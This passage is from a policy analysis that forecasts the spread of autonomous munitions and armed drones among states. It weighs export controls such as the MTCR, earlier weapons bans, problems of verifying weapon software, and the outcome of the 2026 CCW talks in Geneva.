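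More sophisticated statistics cannot remove the problem. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves that when imitation drives adoption, no unbiased method can learn the final number of adopters from the data until at least two-thirds of the way to the peak. The number of adoptions needed grows with the population to the power of two-thirds, which for 193 states is about 33. The proof concerns very large populations, so 33 is only a rough guide, but ten assumed owners of autonomous munitions are clearly too few. The final number of adopters has to be estimated from outside the data, such as from a count of states with both a motive and access to a seller.

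A forecast that avoids all these mistakes can still be wrong if a new seller enters the market. The number of states owning armed drones rose from 3 to 21 in the 2010s, which implies an annual hazard of 1.1%. Projecting that rate to March 2025 gives 31 owners, but the observed count was 48. The counts of 21 and 48 come from different datasets, but sales by Turkey, a new seller, account for most of the gap between the projection and the observed count.

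### Signs that should prompt a revision

Forecasters can watch for changes in supply before they affect the number of owners. In January 2026 a Russian Orion-E appeared at an Ethiopian air show, apparently the first export of that armed drone. In September Serbia opened a plant to assemble Israeli drones. Both countries already had armed drones, so neither event adds an owner, but each could make it easier for other states to buy them. By contrast, Malaysia's reported wish to double its fleet is weak evidence of how many states will own armed drones.

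| Sign | What to change |
|---|---|
| A company delivers munitions with the autonomous mode included | Raise the hazard for every state it is willing to supply |
| A country starts exporting, or licenses a plant abroad | Raise the hazard for likely customers, including those other sellers refuse |
| A state's rival fields the weapon | Raise that state's hazard, and widen the range for the total |
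| Independent investigators confirm that a munition chose its own target and hit it | Raise q, because other governments now have something to copy |
| Several deliveries slip, or a war absorbs a seller's output | Lower the forecast for the next year or two but leave the ceiling alone |
| A tracker closes or changes its rules | Recalculate the starting count and do not join the two series |

The last of these has already happened with armed drones. The think tank New America last updated its well-known tracker, World of Drones, in July 2020, just before the fastest period of growth.

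It helps to decide in advance how large a surprise would justify changing the hazard. With ten owners and a hazard of 2.5%, the expected number of new states fielding autonomous munitions in 2027 is between four and five. If the states were independent, there would be only about a one in ten chance that the number fell outside the range of two to eight. A result outside that range would be a good reason to change the hazard.

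## Judging which arms controls could slow the spread

New arms controls would be another reason to change a hazard rate, but only if they obstruct a route states actually use to get the weapon. An export ban, for example, does not stop a country's own engineers from assembling a drone from hobby parts.

### Three routes to an autonomous weapon

Most states that acquire off-the-shelf autonomous munitions will buy them abroad. The seller's government can refuse an export licence, or grant one on condition that the manufacturer leaves out the autonomous mode. A refusal also denies the buyer the instructors and maintenance that sellers often provide. Export limits should therefore hold back states with weak industries and inexperienced forces the most, provided that no other seller supplies them.

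Weapons also reach users whom the original seller never approved. Soldiers steal and sell them, enemies capture them, and governments pass them on. Chinese Wing Loong drones flew over Libya despite a UN arms embargo, and UN investigators linked them to the United Arab Emirates. Sellers can insist on guarded depots and checks on resale, or write software that stops working unless the owner enters a fresh code. These supply controls matter more for armed groups than for states, because a group can do a lot of damage with ten stolen munitions, while an army needs regular deliveries to maintain trained units. Captured weapons can still help a state build its own. Iran obtained an American Sentinel surveillance drone in 2011 and later produced aircraft of the same shape.

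Domestic production from commercial parts is the hardest route to block. Export restrictions on chips and cameras mainly raise costs. Russia's V2U drone contains an Nvidia module despite sanctions, though Russia probably paid extra for it.

A higher price may matter little, as the earlier example of terminal guidance shows. With the hit rates assumed there, guidance saves an army money until it costs $2,000 per drone, twenty times the assumed price of $100. Even if guidance only doubled the hit rate to 30%, it would be worth up to $500. Sanctions rarely raise the price of a common component that much. They work better on parts with few makers, such as jet engines.

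Other controls apply however a state gets the weapon. A ban affects whether governments are willing to adopt it. Rules that require testing, legal review or human supervision add to the organisational demands of adopting it, at least for governments that follow them.

| Control | Route it could block | What it acts on | Likely effect on the number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed refusals to export | Finished weapons sold by states | Supply, and organisational capacity where training comes with the sale | Large while there are few sellers, small once one of them stays out |
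| Exports with the autonomous mode removed | Finished weapons sold by states | Supply | More states own munitions than field autonomous ones |
| Guarded depots, resale checks, expiring software codes | Diverted stocks | Supply | Small for states, larger for armed groups |
| Limits on exports of components | Home production | Cost | Small for simple drones, larger for combat jets |
| A ban on possession or use | All | Willingness to adopt | Large only if few governments want the weapon badly |
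| Required tests, reviews and supervision | All | Organisational capacity | Delays among states that comply |

### What the MTCR restricts

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is the best available test of supplier limits, because its members had rules on large drones long before most states wanted armed ones. The G7 countries created it in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Its 35 members now agree on guidelines by consensus, but each government issues its own licences, and nobody penalises a member that ignores the guidelines.

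The guidelines divide exports into two categories. Category I includes complete missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a crude nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. Members are supposed to approve these exports only rarely, under a "strong presumption of denial". They also promise never to export factories for making these missiles and drones. Category II includes other missiles and drones that can fly 300 kilometres, along with many components. Members consider these sales case by case.

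Range here means the farthest an aircraft could fly one way on its fuel, whatever the reach of its radio link. The TB2 therefore counts as a long-range system, even though early models had to stay near their ground station. Applying the thresholds to published figures gives roughly this result:

| Weapon | Approximate payload | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper (United States) | 1,700 kg | I |
| Akinci (Turkey) | 1,500 kg | I |
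| Wing Loong II (China) | 480 kg | II |
| TB2 (Turkey) | 150 kg | II |
| Harpy (Israel) | Under 50 kg | II |
| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | Under 2 kg, with a range of about 10 km | Neither |

These thresholds don't measure autonomy. A Harpy that picks its own target falls into the same category as a munition of the same size that a soldier steers, and most small drones are not in any category.

For years the United States applied the presumption of denial strictly, selling armed Reapers to only a few close allies. From about 2017 it tried to persuade the other members to relax the rule for slower drones, but they did not reach consensus. In July 2020 the Trump administration acted alone, announcing that it would treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. The change covered the Reaper, which flies at less than 500, but would not cover a heavy combat jet.

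Washington has since loosened its reading further. In January 2025 the Biden administration gave officials more freedom to approve Category I missile exports to close partners. That September the State Department said it would review large drones much as it reviews crewed military aircraft. The September change matters more for boutique autonomous weapons because it removes the speed limit that had kept fast, heavy combat drones under the old presumption.

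### Did the limits slow the spread or move the sales?

The Missile Technology Control Regime covers the main drone sellers poorly. Of the five countries that made nearly all recorded drone transfers, only the United States and Turkey are members. Israel says it follows the guidelines voluntarily. China says it applies similar rules, though the members turned down its application in 2004. Iran has made no such commitment.

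China could sell to buyers whom Washington had refused without openly breaking the guidelines, because its main export models carried less than 500 kilograms. The Wing Loong II's 480-kilogram limit is probably not a coincidence. Turkey, a member of the regime, went further. It could sell TB2s freely as Category II aircraft, and it has since exported the Akinci, whose payload puts it well inside Category I.

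American export restrictions probably slowed the spread of drones somewhat. The Emirates and Jordan would have bought American drones if they could, but both had Chinese ones by 2016, so the restrictions delayed them by a few years. Jordan's disappointment with its Chinese aircraft suggests that the restrictions also left some states with less useful drones.

Whether the MTCR itself caused the restraint is less clear. If the guidelines had been the main obstacle, American exports should have risen after July 2020, yet CNAS found that they hardly rose. Price, long waits and Washington's caution about particular buyers must have mattered too. The 2025 change is too recent to judge, and Canada, India and Denmark all signed for their American drones before it.

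The regime has a better record with ballistic missiles. In the early 1990s, Argentina gave up the Condor II missile, which it had been developing with Egyptian and Iraqi involvement, and then joined the regime. American pressure and Argentina's return to civilian rule also contributed. Still, supplier limits had more effect on missiles because few countries could provide the rocket motors and guidance, and nobody was offering a finished substitute. This fits the Gillis' argument about complex weapons.

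On balance, supplier limits delayed some buyers of armed drones, encouraged manufacturers to design drones that fell below the range and payload thresholds, and then moved much of the trade to China and Turkey. A similar agreement on autonomous munitions would need to include Israel, Turkey and China from the start. It would also need a test other than range and payload, such as whether the buyer receives the software that selects targets. Controlling exports will get harder as sellers license plants abroad, because each new plant can become another exporter.

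The Wassenaar Arrangement, a broader export-control group, could in principle adopt such a test for its lists of military and dual-use goods. But China, Israel and Iran are not members, and Russia, which is, could block the change because this group also decides by consensus.

### What states gave up under past bans

Unlike a supplier agreement, a ban is meant to stop governments from wanting or keeping the weapon. To judge whether a ban worked, it helps to ask whether its members would otherwise have had the weapon, since a landlocked state, for example, gives up nothing by renouncing submarines.

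Anti-personnel landmines are the closest parallel to autonomous weapons in cost and simplicity. In May 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and 122 of them signed one in December 1997. More than 160 states eventually joined. They destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and the number of countries producing mines fell from more than fifty to about a dozen by 2024.

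Some of those states gave up a weapon they wanted. Finland had planned to defend its long border with Russia partly with mines, but it joined the ban in 2012 and destroyed about a million of them. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas never joined. But the United States hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991, which suggests that the ban influenced at least one government outside it.

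Restraint on anti-personnel mines weakened as the threat from Russia grew. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty banning them. Ukraine said in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia, left it between December 2025 and February 2026. The ban had lasted for more than 25 years and saved many lives, but it held best where governments did not expect to be invaded. This suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons would have little effect on the states with the highest scores for motive.

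Supporters of an early ban often cite blinding lasers. CCW members prohibited them in October 1995, before any army had used them widely. A Chinese company was already advertising a portable model, and the US Army was close to producing a laser that could damage eyes. The Army cancelled its laser that same month, so the ban stopped at least one programme.

The ban on blinding lasers was also easy to accept. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and dazzle people temporarily. No army had built units around blinding lasers, and no officers' careers depended on them.

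Some states have forgone nuclear weapons that they could afford and had considered building. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty came with inspections, help with civilian nuclear power and, for many members, American protection. A treaty on autonomous weapons would offer few comparable benefits, and a great power is unlikely to promise its allies protection if they give up a munition that costs $35,000.

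| Ban | Did members give up something they wanted? | Substitutes | How it has held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Some did, notably Finland | Anti-vehicle mines, artillery, remotely triggered mines | Well in peacetime, then five states near Russia left |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | A few had early programmes | Dazzling lasers and ordinary weapons | Well, with no known widespread use |
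| Nuclear weapons, 1968 | Several had programmes or could have built them | Protection by an ally | Few new possessors, though other causes contributed |

By these standards, the anti-personnel autonomous weapons that the ICRC wants to ban are the best candidate. Few states, if any, have fielded them, so governments would have little to destroy and few officers would object. Armies would also accept a ban more easily if they had a good substitute. Drones that trail an optical cable could be one, because a pilot can control them despite jamming. Munitions that hunt radars or missile launchers are harder to give up because they already exist, several armies value them, and a radar may switch off before a person can approve the attack.

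### Checking a setting in software

Inspectors can verify a ban on objects by counting them. They can watch an army blow up its mines, or weigh nuclear material and seal storerooms. With autonomous weapons, the forbidden and permitted versions may be the same object with different software. Even a permitted munition may need a camera and processor to follow a target that a soldier has marked.

To verify the software in a government's munitions, inspectors would need the source code, proof that the weapons in storage run the same code, and some way to know that nobody would replace it later. Few governments would agree to this, because an enemy who obtained the code could also learn how to deceive the weapon. Tests on a firing range reveal less than they seem to, since a programmer could disable a mode at that location or until a certain date.

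American and Soviet negotiators faced a milder form of this problem when they needed to distinguish bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles from similar aircraft that did not. The SALT II agreement of 1979 required visible differences related to the aircraft's function, which satellites could check. The equivalent for drones might be a ban on processors capable of recognising images in certain munitions. Such a ban would also outlaw terminal guidance, which Ukraine and Russia now depend on, so it has little chance of being adopted for ordinary drones. It might work for a narrow class of weapon that doesn't need onboard vision.

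Records made at the time of an attack are a more promising approach. Each weapon could store who launched it, what target that person had selected and what the software did next, with a digital seal that reveals later changes. An investigator could then ask for the record of a disputed strike without seeing all the code. This would help establish responsibility but would not reveal undeclared weapons. Because a munition often destroys its memory when it explodes, the launcher would also have to keep a copy of any data it received.

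A ban can be useful even if verification is weak. Neither the mine ban nor the ban on blinding lasers has routine inspections by an international body. Members have relied on journalists, campaigners and one another to notice violations. But an illegal software mode, unlike a mine in the ground, leaves very little for a journalist to find. Governments that fear a rival's secret autonomous mode may therefore want to keep the option themselves, even if they would prefer that neither side had it.

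### What delegates agreed in Geneva

The CCW's members held their seventh review conference in November 2026, two months after agreeing a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set a 2026 deadline for opening treaty negotiations, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening them.

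They did not succeed. The delegates instead gave their expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and according to JURIST they put off deciding whether it will be binding until the experts finish drafting. All 128 parties had to agree, so any one could block a stronger decision. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu calls the result a "significant achievement" but admits that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

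The wording changed a great deal on the last night. Løvold (2026) gives the fullest account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for a fund that campaigns for a treaty, so his interpretation is partisan, but he describes the drafts in detail. On Friday afternoon delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", which became a "protocol" and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. A version from about two in the morning still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had gone. A Reuters report from Friday evening, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026), supports part of this account, since the draft Reuters saw already avoided any immediate commitment to binding rules.

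Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Løvold writes that Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, cites diplomats who said that the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept while Russia was stalling. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Reuters.

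China's position is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny lists it among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. But in a 2022 paper for the CCW, China called lethal weapons "unacceptable" only if they met several criteria, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they can expand their own abilities by learning. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban built on that definition and still field everything it has paraded in Beijing.

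European governments disagreed. Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the push for a treaty. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), France, Germany and Italy, but not Britain, joined a statement by 50 states in October asking for a strict mandate, with 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The same website's November summary lists France, Germany and Britain among the countries that resisted a binding law. France and Germany may have been willing to negotiate without promising to accept a binding result, or the reporting may have oversimplified. A forecaster should record them as favouring negotiations and leave their view of a treaty open.

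Counts of the states that support a binding instrument vary because they measure different things. Automated Decision Research, a monitoring group, lists 130 states that have ever expressed general support for one. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that, during the conference, supported negotiating one or were open to it. Support is lower among the most active states. Of the 26 that spoke most often at the expert group's March session, Automated Decision Research found that 13 favoured a binding instrument, 8 did not and 5 had not stated a position.

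The UN General Assembly has no consensus rule, so its votes show more clearly how isolated the opponents are. In October 2026, 163 states voted for the latest resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, which handles disarmament, according to Stop Killer Robots (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The group recorded votes of 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions in 2025 (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*) and 161 to 3 with 13 abstentions in 2024 (*161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). These resolutions are not binding, and voting for more talks does not commit a state to signing a treaty.

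The United States has hardened its position at the UN. It voted for a separate resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, which it said could lead to a global system of governance (Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). Only Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi joined it in voting against the 2025 resolution.

Whether binding rules slow the spread depends less on how many states support them than on whether the states that make the weapons do. Of the five main drone sellers, the United States and Israel oppose such rules, and Turkey reportedly resisted them. According to Bot Mutiny, China and Iran have expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. But China's own definition of the weapons would restrict it very little, and Iran is not a party to the CCW.

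### A treaty without the main producers

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now work outside the CCW. The convention's members last agreed new limits on a weapon in 1996, and Russia can block the next text too. Willing states could instead negotiate a separate treaty, as states did to ban mines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that governments can negotiate such a treaty within 15 months.

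A separate process could also include countries that the CCW leaves out. Egypt, which has not ratified the convention, protested the exclusion of non-members. Supporters mainly hope that a clear ban will eventually stigmatize autonomous weapons, so that even governments outside the treaty hesitate to buy them. The long American restraint on landmines is the best evidence for this.

Sceptics reply that such a treaty would mostly bind states that were not going to build the weapons. It might also take pressure off the large producers to accept any agreement. Brazil wants a binding treaty, but its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, urged delegates to compromise because leaving Geneva with nothing would be "terrible for the world". A weak agreement that includes Russia and the United States would at least keep them in the talks, which have already lasted more than a decade.

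In the illustrative forecast for autonomous munitions, a treaty's effect depends heavily on which states join. The forecast starts with ten owners, and a hazard of 2.5% a year adds about 17 more in four years. Suppose 100 of the other 183 states join a treaty and all comply. If they were as likely as the rest to acquire the munitions, the treaty would prevent nine or ten new owners. If their hazard were only 1%, and that of the states outside the treaty correspondingly higher, it would prevent about four. An agreement among sellers that cut every state's hazard from 2.5% to 1% would prevent about ten, even if no buyer renounced the munitions.

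A treaty could slow the spread if it banned exports as well as possession and a major seller joined. Turkey or Israel would add more to its effect than fifty states with no arms industry. Neither looks likely to join soon, since both earn money and influence from selling autonomous weapons.

### Rules of use and confidence-building

The alternative is to accept that the weapons will spread and try to limit the harm they do. The United States largely wants each government to apply its own controls in line with humanitarian law. Such controls could require realistic tests, limit the time and area in which a weapon may search, or require that a trained person be able to stop it. Armies can adopt these rules without trusting their rivals, because a weapon that attacks the wrong target is a problem for its owner too.

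Confidence-building measures aim to prevent misunderstandings between rivals. The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea is a useful model. It set rules for how ships and aircraft should behave and signal near each other, without limiting the number of ships, and naval officers met every year to review complaints. Rivals could agree on similar rules for uncrewed boats and aircraft, such as how far they must stay from another country's ships or how to signal a malfunction. American officials said that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons in the same week as the Geneva conference, so a limited understanding between the two largest powers is at least conceivable.

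One objection to voluntary measures is that they are weakest in war, when they matter most. A government that is losing can shorten its tests and widen the areas its weapons search overnight, and outsiders would find the change as hard to detect as a hidden software mode. Rules of use are therefore a poor substitute for a ban on the most dangerous types, but they may still help in peacetime, when most accidents between rivals would occur.

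### What diffusion theory adds

Adoption-capacity theory leaves out why governments want a weapon, so it cannot be used to predict who would sign a treaty banning it or whether a stigma against it would develop. The theories about threat and norms are more useful here, but they lead to opposite predictions. If norms matter most, even a treaty without the great powers could slow adoption among states that copy respected militaries. If threat matters most, the treaty will hold in South America and fail along Russia's border, as the mine ban did.

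The theory gives a clearer prediction about rules of use. Strict tests and legal reviews require skilled staff and organisational change, while adopting autonomous weapons otherwise requires little organisational change. Such rules should therefore slow adoption among governments that take them seriously, and the armies that do adopt should be the more competent ones. The rules will not delay governments that ignore them. Sharing test methods and training could have the opposite effect, because it makes the weapons easier for armies to absorb. A programme meant to promote responsible use may therefore also help more armies to field them.

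A government cannot learn from a theory of diffusion whether slower spread is worth the drawbacks. Reducing the number of owners may not reduce attacks if the remaining owners are the ones at war. A ban that keeps autonomous weapons from a small democracy but not from its larger neighbour could even make an invasion more tempting.

The time it takes to negotiate these agreements and bring them into force limits how much they can change a forecast for 2030. The ban on blinding lasers took 33 months from adoption to entry into force. If the CCW's members adopted a binding protocol in November 2028, the earliest date that the new mandate makes likely, it would enter into force around August 2031 after the same interval. The mine ban took 14 months to negotiate and another 15 to enter into force. At that pace, a separate treaty whose negotiations began in January 2027 would bind its members by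 about June 2029. Export decisions can take effect much sooner, because a seller's government can attach a condition to the next licence it signs.
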